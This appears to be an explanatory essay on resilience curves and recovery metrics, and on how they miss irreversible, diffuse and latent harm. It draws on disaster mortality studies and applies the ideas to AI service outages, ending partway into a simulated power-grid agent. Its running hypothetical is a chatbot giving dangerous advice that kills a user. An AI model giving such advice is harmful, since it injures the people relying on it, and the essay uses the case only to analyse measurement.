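# Resilience metrics and irreversible harm in AI deployment

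## What recovery metrics measure and what counts as irreversible

In engineering and disaster research, resilience is a system's ability to withstand a disruption and recover from it. Researchers usually measure it by tracking the system's performance over time. After an earthquake or storm, they record how far the output of a power grid, port or hospital fell and how long it took to recover. Operators of artificial intelligence (AI) services can use the same measures, because those services also fail and recover.

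Suppose a chatbot starts giving dangerous answers, and one user acts on an answer and dies before the operator takes the chatbot offline. The operator has a repaired version running an hour later. The chatbot does well on the usual recovery metrics because full service returned quickly, but those metrics leave out the user's death, which can't be reversed. How much of the harm from AI systems is irreversible, and what would one have to measure to account for it?

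### The resilience curve

A resilience curve is a graph of a system's performance over time, from before a shock through the drop to the recovery. Q(t) is performance at time t as a percentage of its normal level. *Infrastructure Resilience Curves* (Poulin and Kane, 2021), a review of 273 publications, traces the idea to a 2003 paper by the earthquake engineer Michel Bruneau and colleagues. Bruneau's group wanted fewer failures, smaller consequences when something does fail, and faster recovery. Their original curve forms a triangle, in which performance drops at once, repair begins immediately, and performance recovers in a roughly straight line. Later researchers allowed for failures that spread for a while and for a flat stretch at the bottom before repair begins, which makes the shape a trapezoid.

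Most of what people read off such a curve comes down to four numbers. Robustness is the performance that remains at the lowest point: if a storm leaves 40% of households with power, robustness is 40%. Recovery time is the time from the start of a disruption until performance is back at a stated level. Accumulated loss is the area between normal performance and actual performance over a stated period. For a period that runs from 0 to T,

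L(T) = ∫₀ᵀ (100 − Q(t)) dt

The unit is the percent-day. A day with no service at all costs 100 percent-days, and so do ten days at 90%. The fourth number is the ratio of the actual area under the curve to the area one would expect with no disruption:

R(T) = ∫₀ᵀ Q(t) dt ÷ 100T = 1 − L(T) ÷ 100T

The ratio equals 1 for a service that never faltered and 0 for one that never worked. Many papers call this ratio "resilience". Poulin and Kane advise against the label, arguing that no single number from a single curve can describe a system, but they also found that researchers used area measures most.

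A single recovery curve covers only two of Bruneau's three aims. Robustness and accumulated loss measure the consequences of a failure, and recovery time measures the speed of recovery. But each curve starts from a failure that has already happened, so it does not show how many failures occur. To include that number, an analyst has to extend the period to cover many shocks. Some of the studies in the review cover one year, and others cover thirty or a hundred.

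There are many summary numbers besides these four, and Poulin and Kane sort them into six families: magnitudes, durations, areas, rates (how steeply performance falls or climbs), thresholds, and combinations of the others. A threshold measure records whether performance stayed above some critical level, or came back before some deadline. A critical level is a tolerance if somebody sets it in advance and crossing it obliges somebody to act. In their review, Poulin and Kane found no agreement on which family is best, and only one publication that compared families directly. It was a traffic simulation in which a threshold measure and an area measure led to different recommendations. To produce a combined score, some researchers add the component numbers and others multiply them. Multiplying makes the whole score zero if any component is zero, which may be a defect, depending on what the zero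 represents.

### A worked example of permanent loss

In a hypothetical example, a service's performance falls from 100% to 40% at time 0. It then climbs in a straight line to 95% over ten days and stays there permanently.

The invented service climbs 5.5 percentage points a day. If recovery means getting back to 90%, the recovery time is 50 ÷ 5.5, or about 9.1 days. If it means getting back to 100%, the recovery time is undefined. Analysts often choose a lower threshold to avoid this problem. One transit study in the review counted recovery as complete at 95% of daily ridership, and by that rule the invented service recovers on day 10.

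Over those ten days the shortfall shrinks steadily from 60 points to 5, an average of 32.5, so the accumulated loss is 325 percent-days. The loss then grows by 5 percent-days every day, reaching 325 + (990 × 5) = 5,275 by day 1,000. The area ratio improves over the same period because the average shortfall falls.

| Period counted | Accumulated loss (percent-days) | Area ratio | Area ratio if 95% becomes the new "normal" |
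| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 days | 325 | 0.675 | 0.711 |
| 30 days | 425 | 0.858 | 0.904 |
| 100 days | 775 | 0.923 | 0.971 |
| 365 days | 2,100 | 0.942 | 0.992 |
| 1,000 days | 5,275 | 0.947 | 0.997 |

Counting over a longer period makes the loss from the same curve sixteen times worse, yet raises the score from 0.675 to about 0.947. The score is approaching 0.95, the level at which the service settled, so it still reflects the permanent loss of 0.05. But a reader who sees it climb month after month will naturally think that the service is improving, when nothing has improved since day 10. Poulin and Kane note a similar problem with systems that recover fully, where the ratio approaches 1 over a long enough period, however bad the crash was. It helps to publish the length of the period and the final level, 95%, alongside the score.

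Lowering the baseline is a less obvious way to hide permanent loss, as the last column of the table shows. Permanent loss is the part of a loss that no repair, payment or waiting restores. Suppose the missing 5% are households that have moved away, or whose homes no longer exist. A utility cannot reconnect them, and its engineers may reasonably want a measure of their own work that leaves such households out. At least one study in the review did this by subtracting "permanently lost customers" from the baseline. The adjustment can be large. Three years after Hurricane Katrina, some regions had half as many electricity customers as before the storm. In the invented case, the new baseline makes the service fully recovered on day 10, and the accumulated loss stops at 275 percent-days. This describes the repair crews' work fairly but leaves out the people who did worst.

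The chatbot can go through the same arithmetic. Give it one million users, and let Q(t) be the share of them who have a working service. An hour offline for everybody costs 100 ÷ 24, or about 4.2 percent-days. One user who never comes back lowers Q(t) by 0.0001 of a percentage point. At that rate the user's absence needs roughly 41,700 days, or 114 years, to add up to as much as the one-hour outage. If the operator drops departed users from the baseline, it never adds up to anything. There is no slip in the calculation. Its unit is a day of chatbot service for one person, which is a sensible unit for outages and a useless one for deaths. (Some disaster studies do bring deaths into the curve; one earthquake study in the review isolated those "due to health care capacity".)

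### Irreversible, diffuse and latent harm

The death is clearly irreversible. Most other cases need a definition, because in one sense every loss is irreversible. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein observes in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008) that time runs one way, so if Jones plays tennis this afternoon instead of working, the afternoon of work is lost forever. By that standard the hour of lost chatbot service is irreversible too, and the term no longer distinguishes it from the death.

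Sunstein thinks that concern about irreversible environmental damage involves two different ideas. The first, from economics, is about lost options. When nobody yet knows how bad a harm will be, it can be worth paying a premium for precautions that preserve the ability to prevent it later, much as an investor pays for the right to buy a share at a fixed price without any obligation to buy. Sunstein finds that this fits climate change. The second, from environmental ethics, is about things so distinctive that nothing can replace them, such as a species. Their value need not be infinite, and people do put prices on risks to them, but a gain of some other kind does not replace what is lost. This second idea does not determine how much to spend on precaution, but it implies that treating the loss as an ordinary cost misdescribes it.

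Both ideas apply to AI deployment. A company gives up an option when it releases something it cannot later withdraw, even if no one is ever harmed. If someone dies, that is a loss of the distinctive kind, whether or not anyone had options to preserve.

For AI, *Beyond Remediation* (Duseja, 2026), which proposes a threshold for preventive regulation, calls a harm "effectively irreversible" when "restoration to functional equivalence is not feasible" within the time that matters for governance. Requiring only functional equivalence avoids Sunstein's tennis problem, because a replacement server that does the same job as the burnt one is good enough. The time limit means that a harm that could be undone in two hundred years still counts as practically permanent.

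Whether a harm counts as reversible depends on whose time horizon is used. Suppose a court takes six years to clear a false record that an automated system attached to a job applicant's name. The harm is reversible on the timescale of courts and regulators, but if the applicant was 60 at the start, it ended their career. It seems better, then, to define irreversible harm as harm after which nobody can restore an equivalent state within a period that matters to those affected. This definition is less precise, since the period will differ from one person to the next.

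Irreversibility is easy to confuse with two other properties that also undermine recovery metrics, but for different reasons. One is diffuseness, where harm is spread over so many people that no single case stands out. Suppose a small change to a chatbot wastes ten minutes of each of its million users' time. The total is about 19 years, but no user would bother to complain, and each could make up the ten minutes by the next day. A resilience curve can show this harm if someone plots the right quantity and can distinguish a dip of a fraction of a percent from normal variation. But the curve can't determine how much weight the harm should get. An area measure treats a 1% shortfall for 1,000 days as equal to a total outage for ten days. Poulin and Kane note that researchers mostly assume this kind of equality, and cite one author who considers it "open for debate".

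Latent harm becomes visible only long after its cause, so its measured recovery time depends on when the count starts. The detection delay is the time between the start of a harm and the moment someone able to act recognises it. During that time the curve on the operator's screen stays flat at 100, and it can be corrected only afterwards. Suppose an automated billing system starts overcharging people in January, an auditor notices three years later, and engineers correct the fault in two days. The recovery time is two days if counted from the discovery, but three years and two days if counted from the first wrong bill. An organisation that reports only the shorter figure will look better the less it monitors, because a fault that nobody finds has no recovery time to report.

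A harm can have one of these properties without the others. The chatbot death was irreversible, but it was neither diffuse nor latent. The wasted minutes were diffuse, and any one user's loss was trivial to make up for. The overcharging was latent, and a refund with interest would probably put it right for most customers, though not for someone who lost a home over the unpaid bills. The properties can also occur together, and then each makes the others harder to deal with, because a diffuse harm takes longer to notice and a longer delay gives more people time to suffer harm that no refund can undo.

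Irreversibility and severity are different. In *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2012), a guide for businesses, the United Nations judges the severity of an impact by its gravity, the number of people it affects or will affect, including through delayed effects, and whether anyone can remedy it. A grave illness may be curable, and most people would not call a small scar a disaster even though it is permanent.

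### Restoring a system, restoring a person, paying a person

Engineers use "recovery" to refer to the system, while writers on law and justice focus on the people affected. The United Nations guide measures "irremediability" by the limits on returning those people to a situation at least equivalent to the one they were in before. Money is relevant only to the extent that it can bring about that restoration, so a settlement, however large, does not by itself make a harm reversible.

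The UN General Assembly's *Basic Principles and Guidelines on the Right to a Remedy and Reparation* (2005) distinguish between restitution, compensation and rehabilitation. Restitution returns the victim to the original situation where possible, for example by restoring a job, a home, liberty or citizenship. Compensation pays for damage that can be assessed in money. Rehabilitation provides medical, psychological, legal and social help. The General Assembly wrote these principles for gross violations of human rights, which most AI failures are not, but the distinctions still apply. A person whose account was closed by a faulty system might get the account back, be paid for lost business, or get help with the consequences, and may receive one of these without the others.

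Page and Heyward (2017), in *Compensating for Climate Change Loss and Damage*, offer a way to tell whether a payment restores a victim or only acknowledges a loss. Drawing on the philosopher Robert Goodin, they hold that compensation should make victims "whole again", which means as well off as they would have been without the loss and able to go on with the life they had chosen. Returning a lost object is neither necessary nor always enough, because what matters is the role it played. Some objects are means to an end and can be replaced by other means, while others are constituents of what the person values. Their example is a 2005 petition by Inuit groups about the decline of caribou. Food from the local shop can replace caribou as food, but it can't replace the hunt, which the petition presented, along with the skills and knowledge that had grown up around it, as part of what made Inuit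 communities distinct.

On this account, a freelancer who loses a day's income to an outage has lost a means, and an equal payment fully compensates for it. After a death, no payment can compensate the person most wronged. The General Assembly's principles also allow the immediate family to count as victims. If a parent dies, money can replace the family's lost income but not the parent. Compensation may therefore restore part of a loss and leave the rest permanent, and a ledger entry that reads only "settled" does not distinguish the two.

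Whether a thing is a means or a constituent depends on the person, which is an obvious problem for anyone who wants a metric. One river can be a water supply to one neighbour, a place to swim for another and the home of a god for a third, and no sensor in the river can detect the difference. Page and Heyward accept that people will disagree about particular cases. They suggest listening to how those affected explain the thing's importance, since people have more to say about a burial ground than about a convenient field. That is reasonable advice for a tribunal, but the process is slow, does not scale to a million users, and gives people with a claim a reason to embellish. In a later essay, *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (2018), Sunstein counts losses as irreparable when something can be done but not enough, and adds that outsiders may never know whether it is enough. An engineer can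 check that a server is running again, but it is partly up to the person harmed to say whether they are whole again.

There are therefore at least three correct ways to define the end of the chatbot incident: when the service came back, which was within the hour; when the company pays the family, which might be two years later; and when the user recovers, which has no date. A report that gives an end date should state which definition it uses.

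### Questions to ask of a curve

Before applying a resilience curve to an AI incident, one has to know what the vertical axis measures, whose performance it shows, when timing starts and stops, and what the curve leaves out. People who draw these curves do not always state these choices, and changing any one of them can change the result.

For the vertical axis, Poulin and Kane distinguish a system's availability (how much of it works), its productivity (how much service it delivers relative to demand) and the quality of the service. Availability is the most common choice and generally the easiest to model. For a chatbot, these might be the share of users who can log in, the number of requests it answers, and whether the answers are good. In the invented case, the chatbot was online and answering everybody when it gave the fatal advice, so availability and productivity were both at 100. They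 dropped only when the operator rightly switched the chatbot off. Of the three measures, only quality would have fallen when the chatbot gave the advice.

People also judge the same system by different measures. A utility's staff may care about working equipment, while its customers care about whether the lights come on. One study in the review compared five groups of stakeholders on five performance measures and found that the value of an investment varied widely with the weight each received. Averages can also mislead. If 99 users are back to normal within a day and one never recovers, the average curve levels off at 99%, even though no user is at 99%. Percentages also hide population size. Researchers have compared recovery after the 2011 Tohoku earthquake across Japanese prefectures, some with more than nine million people and some with fewer than one million, so the same percentage drop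 can affect very different numbers of households.

Analysts can measure recovery time from exposure to the hazard, the first drop in performance, the moment the failure stops spreading, or the start of repair. They can stop measuring at full recovery, at a threshold, or on a date fixed beforehand. Strzoda, Grochla and Muñoz-Carpena (2026), in *Resilience Analysis Through Automated Stage Identification and Quantitative Assessment*, point out that every summary number depends on where these boundaries fall, and that the results depend on the analyst when the boundaries are drawn by hand. They instead trained machine-learning models to find the boundaries, using simulated failures in wireless networks. The best models' estimates of the overall resilience measures were off by less than 1% on average for networks, and by between about 2% and 10% for a simulated airport in severe weather, which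 the models had never seen. This method makes results more consistent, but the models have no category for a system that settles permanently at 95% of its earlier performance. Performance in the network data returned to its old level after each failure, so the researchers gave the period after recovery the same label as the period before the shock.

The definition of a resilience curve partly determines which harms it leaves out. When selecting publications for their review, Poulin and Kane excluded graphs of quantities that only accumulate, such as total economic loss over time, because these graphs cannot show recovery. A running count of deaths would also fall under this exclusion because it never decreases.

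## How disaster research counts deaths and late losses

Disaster researchers have tried to put deaths on a recovery curve. When Michel Bruneau's group defined resilience in 2003, they listed lives lost first among the consequences that a resilient community should reduce. In *Seismic Resilience of Communities* (2004), Bruneau and Andrei Reinhorn applied the definition to hospitals after earthquakes and first had to choose what the curve's vertical axis would measure. They found this hard to define for a hospital, let alone quantify, whereas a power grid has obvious measures such as kilowatts or the number of households with power.

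### Two curves for a hospital

Bruneau and Reinhorn's first option plots the healthy share of the population. The 100% line represents everyone in the area who would be healthy without the earthquake. They correct this line for natural population growth, because otherwise new births would slowly fill the gap left by the dead. The curve drops when the earthquake strikes and buildings kill some people and injure others. It rises again as the injured heal, but levels off below 100% because the deaths are permanent.

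The permanent loss from an earthquake depends partly on the hospitals. Suppose an earthquake hits a city of 100,000 healthy people, kills 200 of them at once and injures 1,800. The share of the original population that is alive and healthy falls to 98%. In Bruneau and Reinhorn's best case, the hospitals keep working, all the injured recover, and the share rises to 99.8%. If the earthquake also damages the hospitals and 300 of the injured die for lack of treatment, the share rises only to 99.5%. Of that permanent loss, 0.2 points come from the immediate deaths and 0.3 from what Bruneau and Reinhorn call "deaths due to loss in health care capacity", which are the only deaths that stronger hospitals could have prevented.

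A death count alone can't separate the two parts, because some of the 300 might have died even in a perfect hospital. An analyst has to estimate how many people would have died if the hospitals had stayed open. Bruneau and Reinhorn's diagram shows this estimate as a second line above the actual one. When the axis measures deaths, the accumulated loss also has no natural end point, because repair is never complete.

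Their second option measures treatment capacity, in patients per day. They sketch it for California, where a state law requires hospitals to retrofit by 2030 so that they can operate after an earthquake. The curve first drops slightly because some hospitals are likely to close as a result of the law. The earthquake then removes far more capacity. Staff briefly restore some of it by treating people in parking lots, and repair and rebuilding follow, while distant hospitals may absorb the overflow. A patient who dies waiting and a patient who is treated a week late both appear on the curve as missing capacity.

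Bruneau and Reinhorn acknowledged that the first option measures something significant for policy. They favoured the second because it concentrates on buildings and what buildings are for, which engineers know how to quantify. Addressing the whole problem would probably take several government agencies and a lot of money, whereas a smaller engineering project could supply tools for other people's decisions. That seems a reasonable division of labour. But their paper narrows the problem once more before any calculation starts. In the detailed part, the vertical axis is the value of the investment in a building's structure or in its non-structural components, and the probable loss is

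probable loss = probability of exceeding a damage limit × value of the investment

With a 20% probability and $10 million of fittings, the probable loss is $2 million. Within a few pages, the quantity on the axis has changed from healthy people to patients per day to the value of a building. Each change made the problem easier to calculate but left more of the deaths out of the result, and the engineers expected someone else to include them.

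### Hurricane Maria's death toll

Public health researchers estimated deaths directly, without trying to fit them on a recovery curve. Hurricane Maria struck Puerto Rico on 20 September 2017, and the island's government at first counted 64 deaths. In August 2018 the governor raised the toll to 2,975, according to Axios' *Hurricane Maria's official death count raised to 2,975 after study* (2018).

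The new figure came from a study that the government had commissioned, George Washington University's *Ascertainment of the Estimated Excess Mortality from Hurricane María in Puerto Rico*. Its authors used a method called excess mortality. They took every death registered on the island between July 2010 and August 2017 and fitted a statistical model of how deaths varied with the season, the size of the population, people's age and sex, and the social and economic development of the municipality where they lived. Next they projected the model forward to find how many deaths to expect if no hurricane had come. Then they subtracted:

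excess deaths = Σ (observed deaths − expected deaths)

with the sum running over the months in the study. From September 2017 to February 2018 the registry recorded 16,608 deaths and the model predicted 13,633. The difference is 2,975, with a 95% confidence interval of 2,658 to 3,290.

The first count was so low because it relied on doctors to write the hurricane on the death certificate. The George Washington University team interviewed 26 people involved in certifying and registering deaths. Most physicians had no formal training in completing a death certificate, and some were reluctant to link a death to a hurricane because the judgement seemed subjective and they worried about liability. Registration took an average of 17 days instead of 12, but the certificates were still almost complete on age and sex. The registry was therefore still reliable enough for estimating excess mortality,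 which requires a count of deaths but not a judgement about whether the storm contributed to each one.

Many of the deaths missing from Hurricane Maria's official toll looked like ordinary ones. In a Harvard-led survey of Puerto Rican households, people attributed about a third of the deaths they reported to delayed or prevented medical care, according to PreventionWeb's *Study estimates a prolonged increase in death rate in Puerto Rico*. Cowan, Zavala and colleagues (2025), in *Excess mortality and associated community risk factors related to hurricane Maria*, found more deaths than a year earlier from heart disease, Alzheimer's disease, diabetes, sepsis, hypertension and chronic respiratory disease. *A closer look at indirect causes of death after Hurricane Maria*, which used a different statistical model, found no significant excess from hypertension or chronic respiratory disease, which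 suggests that it is harder to establish what the extra people died of than that they died.

The toll also depends on when the counting stops. The university estimated 1,271 excess deaths by the end of October, 2,098 by the end of December and 2,975 by the end of February. That is 827 in November and December and 877 in January and February, so the excess had not faded when the study ended. A count that stopped at the end of October would have missed 57% of the excess deaths estimated by the end of February. By the end of February, most groups were close to their normal risk, but older men and people in the least developed municipalities were not.

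### Fourteen years after a storm

Six months may still be far too short. In the longest study of this kind, *Mortality caused by tropical cyclones in the United States*, Young and Hsiang (2024) examined all 501 hurricanes and tropical storms that affected the coast of the contiguous United States between 1930 and 2015, and looked for changes in each state's monthly death rate up to 20 years after each storm. The main difficulty is that the storms' effects overlap. In an average month, 149 earlier strikes on individual states were still affecting death rates across the country.

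Young and Hsiang dealt with this by assuming that each strike sets off the same pattern of extra deaths, scaled by its wind speed. They then looked for the pattern that best reproduces the whole record when all the overlapping responses are added together. In simplified form,

D(s, t) = B(s, t) + Σₖ β(k) × W(s, t − k)

Here D is the death rate in state s in month t, and W is the average wind speed that storms brought to the state k months earlier. β(k) is the number of extra deaths per 100,000 people that each metre per second of wind causes k months later. B is everything else: seasons, temperature, lasting differences between states, long-term trends in each state, and national events such as flu outbreaks.

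They found that death rates stayed above normal for 172 months, or just over 14 years. Over that time, each metre per second of wind led to 5.37 extra deaths per 100,000 people. The average strike on a state brought winds of 6.9 metres per second, which gives about 37 extra deaths per 100,000. In a state of ten million people, that is 3,700 deaths, or 21 to 22 a month, too few for a doctor or local official to notice when roughly 7,000 people die there every month anyway. The excess also built slowly and peaked nearly six years after landfall.

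Young and Hsiang estimate that the average storm leads to a total of between 7,170 and 11,430 deaths. The average in US government statistics is 24. They also estimate that storms contributed to between 3.2% and 5.1% of all deaths in the contiguous United States.

Carrier Management (2024) quoted Young as saying that the two had expected a delayed effect of perhaps six months or a year. When they saw the results, they suspected an error in their calculations, so they tested the model on false data by shuffling the storms at random in four different ways and rerunning the analysis each time. A sound model should find no effect of a storm that never happened, and theirs found none. Simpler versions, which left out some of the terms in B, failed at least one of these tests.

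The range of 7,170 to 11,430 understates the uncertainty because it reflects only differences between versions of the model, not ordinary statistical error. Young and Hsiang give the 5.37 with a margin of ±1.8, which matches one standard error, so a conventional 95% interval would run from about 2 to about 9. The true effect could plausibly be a third of the central estimate, though even a third of 7,170 is about a hundred times the official figure of 24. Young and Hsiang also measured storms only by their wind, with no direct measure of flooding, and used state-level data.

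The study does not identify how the storms kill people. Young and Hsiang suggest, among other possibilities, that families spend their retirement savings on repairs and later cut back on health care, or that younger relatives move away and leave older ones without help. The timing of infant deaths supports the idea of a long, indirect chain of causes. Of the excess infant deaths, 99% came more than 21 months after the storm, so those infants had not been conceived when it hit.

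*Short-term excess mortality following tropical cyclones in the United States* covers 179 storms between 1988 and 2019, and compares actual and expected deaths only for the month of each storm and the month after. The deadliest was Hurricane Katrina, with an estimated 1,491 excess deaths (95% interval 563 to 3,206), far fewer than Young and Hsiang attribute to an average storm. The two sets of findings don't necessarily conflict, because the month of landfall accounts for just 0.6% of the eventual total in Young and Hsiang's results.

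### A rebuilt port without its cargo

Economic losses can also outlast the repairs. An earthquake severely damaged the port of Kobe, Japan, in January 1995. The Los Angeles Times article *Post-Quake Recovery of Kobe's Port in Doubt* cites a manager at the cargo firm Kamigumi, who said that by September the port could handle all of its previous tonnage, with a third of the berths back in use and dockworkers on shifts around the clock. Only 63% of the container business had come back, and the manager thought a return to the old level "won't be possible".

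Engineers finished restoring the port of Kobe's facilities by the end of March 1997. Five years later, *A Study on the development direction of Kobe port* (Takahashi and Hosoda, 2002) reported that container traffic had still not returned to its level before the earthquake, despite lower handling costs and simpler paperwork. A recovery curve based on working berths and cranes would therefore show Kobe recovering in a little over two years, even though its container traffic had not recovered after seven. Shipping companies had moved cargo to other ports, such as Busan in South Korea, and the rebuilt quays gave them no particular reason to move it back.

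The geographer Stephanie Chang had studied Kobe's recovery before she, Bruneau and colleagues set out the resilience curve in *A Framework to Quantitatively Assess and Enhance the Seismic Resilience of Communities* (2003). Her *Disasters and Transport Systems* (2000) covered loss, recovery and competition at the city's port. In *Measuring Post-Disaster Transportation System Performance* (2001), Chang and Nojima measured how easily people could reach each of Kobe's wards by the damaged transport network. They found large differences between wards that lasted throughout the restoration and that a single curve for the city would have hidden.

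As with the death toll, measuring the port's loss from the earthquake requires an estimate of what would have happened otherwise, rather than a comparison with a fixed "normal" level. Kobe was already losing business before 1995 to rising costs, factories moving abroad and competition from Taiwan and South Korea. If traffic would have declined anyway, the gap between 1994 and 2002 overstates the damage. A comparison with 1994 could also understate it. The Worldfolio, a business publication, later described container traffic as getting back to its old level, some time after 2013. But if world trade had grown in the meantime, the port might have grown with it had there been no earthquake, so a return to the 1994 figure could still leave a loss.

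### Choosing the baseline

These cases suggest two remedies. One is to report deaths separately from the recovery curve, so that a quick repair cannot hide them in an average. The other is to estimate late and indirect harm as an excess over a modelled baseline, over a period long enough to include it. The estimates for Hurricane Maria show how much the choice of baseline can affect the result.

About 8% of Puerto Rico's population left in the months after the hurricane. A smaller population should have fewer deaths, so a model that ignores the departures overestimates expected deaths and underestimates the excess. *Differential and persistent risk of excess mortality from Hurricane Maria* (Santos-Burgoa, Sandberg and colleagues, 2018), the journal version of the university's study, calculates the toll both ways. It gives the official figure of 2,975 when the departures are included and 1,191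 (interval 836 to 1,544) when they are not. The intervals for the two estimates are far from overlapping because each covers only the uncertainty within one set of assumptions, not the chance that the assumptions are wrong.

Other researchers chose different baselines. Science News' *Hurricane Maria's death toll in Puerto Rico topped 1,100* reported that the demographers Alexis Santos-Lozada and Jeffrey Howard based their expected deaths on monthly counts going back to 2010. The Harvard team asked 3,299 randomly chosen households about deaths since the storm and compared the resulting death rate with the official rate for 2016. Cowan and colleagues compared two winters.

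| Estimate | Period | Basis for expected deaths | Deaths attributed to Maria |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First official count | Not fixed | None (death certificates) | 64 |
| Santos-Lozada and Howard | 20 September to December | Monthly deaths since 2010 | 1,139 |
| Harvard survey | 20 September to December | Official death rate in 2016 | 4,645 |
| Santos-Burgoa and colleagues, population unchanged | September to February | Model of deaths since 2010 | 1,191 |
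| Santos-Burgoa and colleagues, departures included | September to February | Same model, smaller population | 2,975 |
| Cowan and colleagues | 13 September to 31 March | Same dates a year earlier | 1,650 |

The survey's figure is the least certain. It rests on a rise in the death rate that PreventionWeb gives as 62%, with an interval from 11% to 114%. Cowan and colleagues subtracted one death count from another without adjusting for the people who had left. Applying the earlier winter's death rate to the smaller population gives an excess of about 2,180 deaths from their own data. The case for including the departures is strong, since people who have moved to Florida will not appear in Puerto Rico's death register. Cowan and colleagues cite a review of all the estimates, which concluded that between 3,000 and 3,500 people may have died when displacement is considered. The disagreement could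 be resolved, but doing so took good data on migration as well as deaths.

When such data are poor, researchers can at least publish a range of estimates. *Drought, armed conflict and population mortality in Somalia, 2014–2018* compares actual deaths with those expected in three scenarios without the crisis: the most likely, a reasonable best case and a reasonable worst case. For example, the best case assumes there would have been no measles, while the worst case assumes as much as actually occurred. Readers can then see how much the estimated toll depends on the assumption about measles.

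A baseline can also include the kind of harm it is used to measure. If Young and Hsiang are right, storms caused 13% of deaths in Florida between 1950 and 2015. Anyone who used Florida's ordinary death rate as the baseline for a new hurricane would then count the late victims of earlier hurricanes as normal deaths.

Even a perfect baseline would not show which deaths a disaster caused. The Maria estimate implies that about 3,000 of 16,608 deaths would not have happened in those months without the storm, but it does not identify which ones. The total is enough to show a government how serious the disaster was, but it is of little use to a family that wants compensation or to anyone who wants to know how much longer a particular victim would have lived.

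### What is missing for AI

Hurricane researchers know the date of landfall and can reconstruct the wind speed in each state, and the law requires every death to be registered. Records are even better for dialysis patients, whose clinics must report a death within two weeks. *Changes in Migration and Mortality Among Patients With Kidney Failure* draws on a US registry of these patients, which made it possible to follow Puerto Rican patients to clinics on the mainland.

 

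For most uses of AI, nobody holds records that link exposure to outcome. A company may know who used its chatbot and when, but it does not learn which of those users later died or lost a home. Death registries list who died, but not whether they had used the chatbot. People scored by a company's or public agency's automated system may not know they were exposed. Exposure also changes whenever the developer updates the model, and there is no equivalent of a wind map to show by how much.

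A comparison group is just as hard to find. Chance determines which state a storm hits, so Young and Hsiang could compare each state with itself before and after a storm. But people choose to use a chatbot, and those who turn to one in a crisis probably differ from those who don't in ways that affect their outcomes. A popular product also reaches most places at about the same time, leaving few regions without it.

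National statistics would not show small effects. The interval around the Hurricane Maria estimate extends more than 300 deaths in either direction. If the hurricane had killed only 64 people, the same method could not have distinguished those deaths from chance variation. An AI system that caused 64 deaths across a much larger country would not detectably change the national total, so researchers would have to compare people who used it with similar people who did not.

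Developers could create some of the missing evidence. If a company gives a new version to a randomly chosen tenth of its users, the rest are a proper comparison group for as long as they keep the old version. That might be a few weeks, and the company would see only the outcomes it records. The excess deaths in Young and Hsiang's data took nearly six years to peak, and by then the whole comparison group would have been using the new version too.

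## Outages of AI services and AI in power grids

On the night of 9 June 2025, a routine software update disconnected many of OpenAI's servers from the network, and ChatGPT began returning errors. It was working normally by the following afternoon. Recovery metrics suit this kind of failure well because there is an obvious way to measure performance, the provider can restore everything that broke, and most users lose little that they can't make up the next day.

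### ChatGPT's outage of June 2025

OpenAI published a timeline with enough detail for an approximate resilience curve. At 11:36 PM Pacific time, an automatic update restarted the program that manages network connections on some of its servers. The restart conflicted with another networking program and deleted the servers' network routes, which made the servers unreachable. Alerts reached the engineers immediately, so the detection delay was close to zero. At 1:45 AM, about 5% of ChatGPT requests were failing. The outage was worst between 2 AM and 8 AM, with a peak error rate of about 35%. The service was close to normal by 8 AM, and OpenAI declared it fully restored at 3 PM.

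At the peak of the outage, 65% of requests still succeeded, so robustness was 65%. The recovery time was 15 hours and 24 minutes if recovery means full restoration, but 8 hours and 24 minutes if it means the return to near-normal service at 8 AM. For companies that use OpenAI's models through its programming interface (API), availability fell to 75% and full recovery took 12 hours and 54 minutes.

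The accumulated loss can only be roughly estimated, because OpenAI gave the peak error rate but not how the rate changed over time. Both estimates below assume an error rate of 5% until 2 AM and a steady decline from 5% to zero after 8 AM. Between 2 AM and 8 AM, the rate stays at 35% in the high estimate. In the low estimate, it rises steadily from 5% to 35% and then falls steadily back to 5%, for an average of 20%.

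| Period (Pacific time) | Hours | Low estimate (percent-hours) | High estimate (percent-hours) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 11:36 PM to 2 AM | 2.4 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 AM to 8 AM | 6 | 120 | 210 |
| 8 AM to 3 PM | 7 | 17.5 | 17.5 |
| Total | 15.4 | 149.5 | 239.5 |

Dividing by 24 gives a loss of 6.2 to 10 percent-days, equivalent to a complete outage of 1.5 to 2.4 hours. If the peak was only a brief spike, the true loss is lower. Over the 30 days of June, the area ratio is between 0.997 and 0.998.

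These are sensible numbers for a company that wants to improve. OpenAI wrote that the outage lasted longer because it had no emergency tool for restoring network connections quickly. If it builds one and the next such outage is shorter, nearly everyone will be better off.

The curve does not show how many requests failed or how the failures were spread across users. The six worst hours fell in the middle of the night in California but between 10 AM and 4 PM in London. An area measure weights every hour equally, so calculating the number of failed requests also requires traffic figures, which OpenAI did not publish. An error rate of 35% could mean that everyone had to resend about every third message, or that about a third of users could not get through at all.

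Later incident summaries are less detailed. OpenAI (2026) gave start and end times 6 hours and 42 minutes apart for an outage on 23 July 2026, but described its depth only as elevated errors for "some users". Two days later, according to OpenAI (2026), a faulty configuration update disrupted the service for 51 minutes, and again for 34 minutes after a gap of an hour and a half. The recovery time is 85 minutes if the two disruptions are added together, or almost three hours if measured from the first error to the last. Without an error rate, nobody outside the company can calculate the accumulated loss for either day.

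Analysts have to track the frequency of outages separately. Mishra, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *Reliability, Resilience and Human Factors Engineering for Trustworthy AI Systems*, made an early attempt to measure this for AI by applying two standard engineering measures to OpenAI's public status data. The failure rate is the number of failures in a given period. The mean time between failures is how long the system runs, on average, before it fails again. Together with the average recovery time, it gives the share of time for which a service is available:

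availability = mean time between failures ÷ (mean time between failures + mean recovery time)

A service that runs for 300 hours between failures and takes 3 hours to recover is available 99% of the time. This figure depends on what counts as a failure. Mishra and colleagues count any deviation from expected performance, which would include dangerous advice from an otherwise working chatbot. A status page mainly records errors and slow responses. They also point out that developers keep replacing AI models with versions that are supposed to work better, and that a model can deteriorate quickly when the data it receives changes. Past failure rates may therefore be a poor way to predict future ones.

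### AI agents in a simulated power grid

Grid operators must keep power lines from overloading. When a line gets congested, they can reroute power by changing connections at substations, or alter how much each plant generates. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos, 2025) examines an AI agent that chooses such actions. The agent learned by trial and error in a simulator that gave it points for running the grid well. In practice, an agent like this would advise a human dispatcher, but in the tests it ran a small simulated network by itself, in five-minute steps, for up to 28 days at a time.

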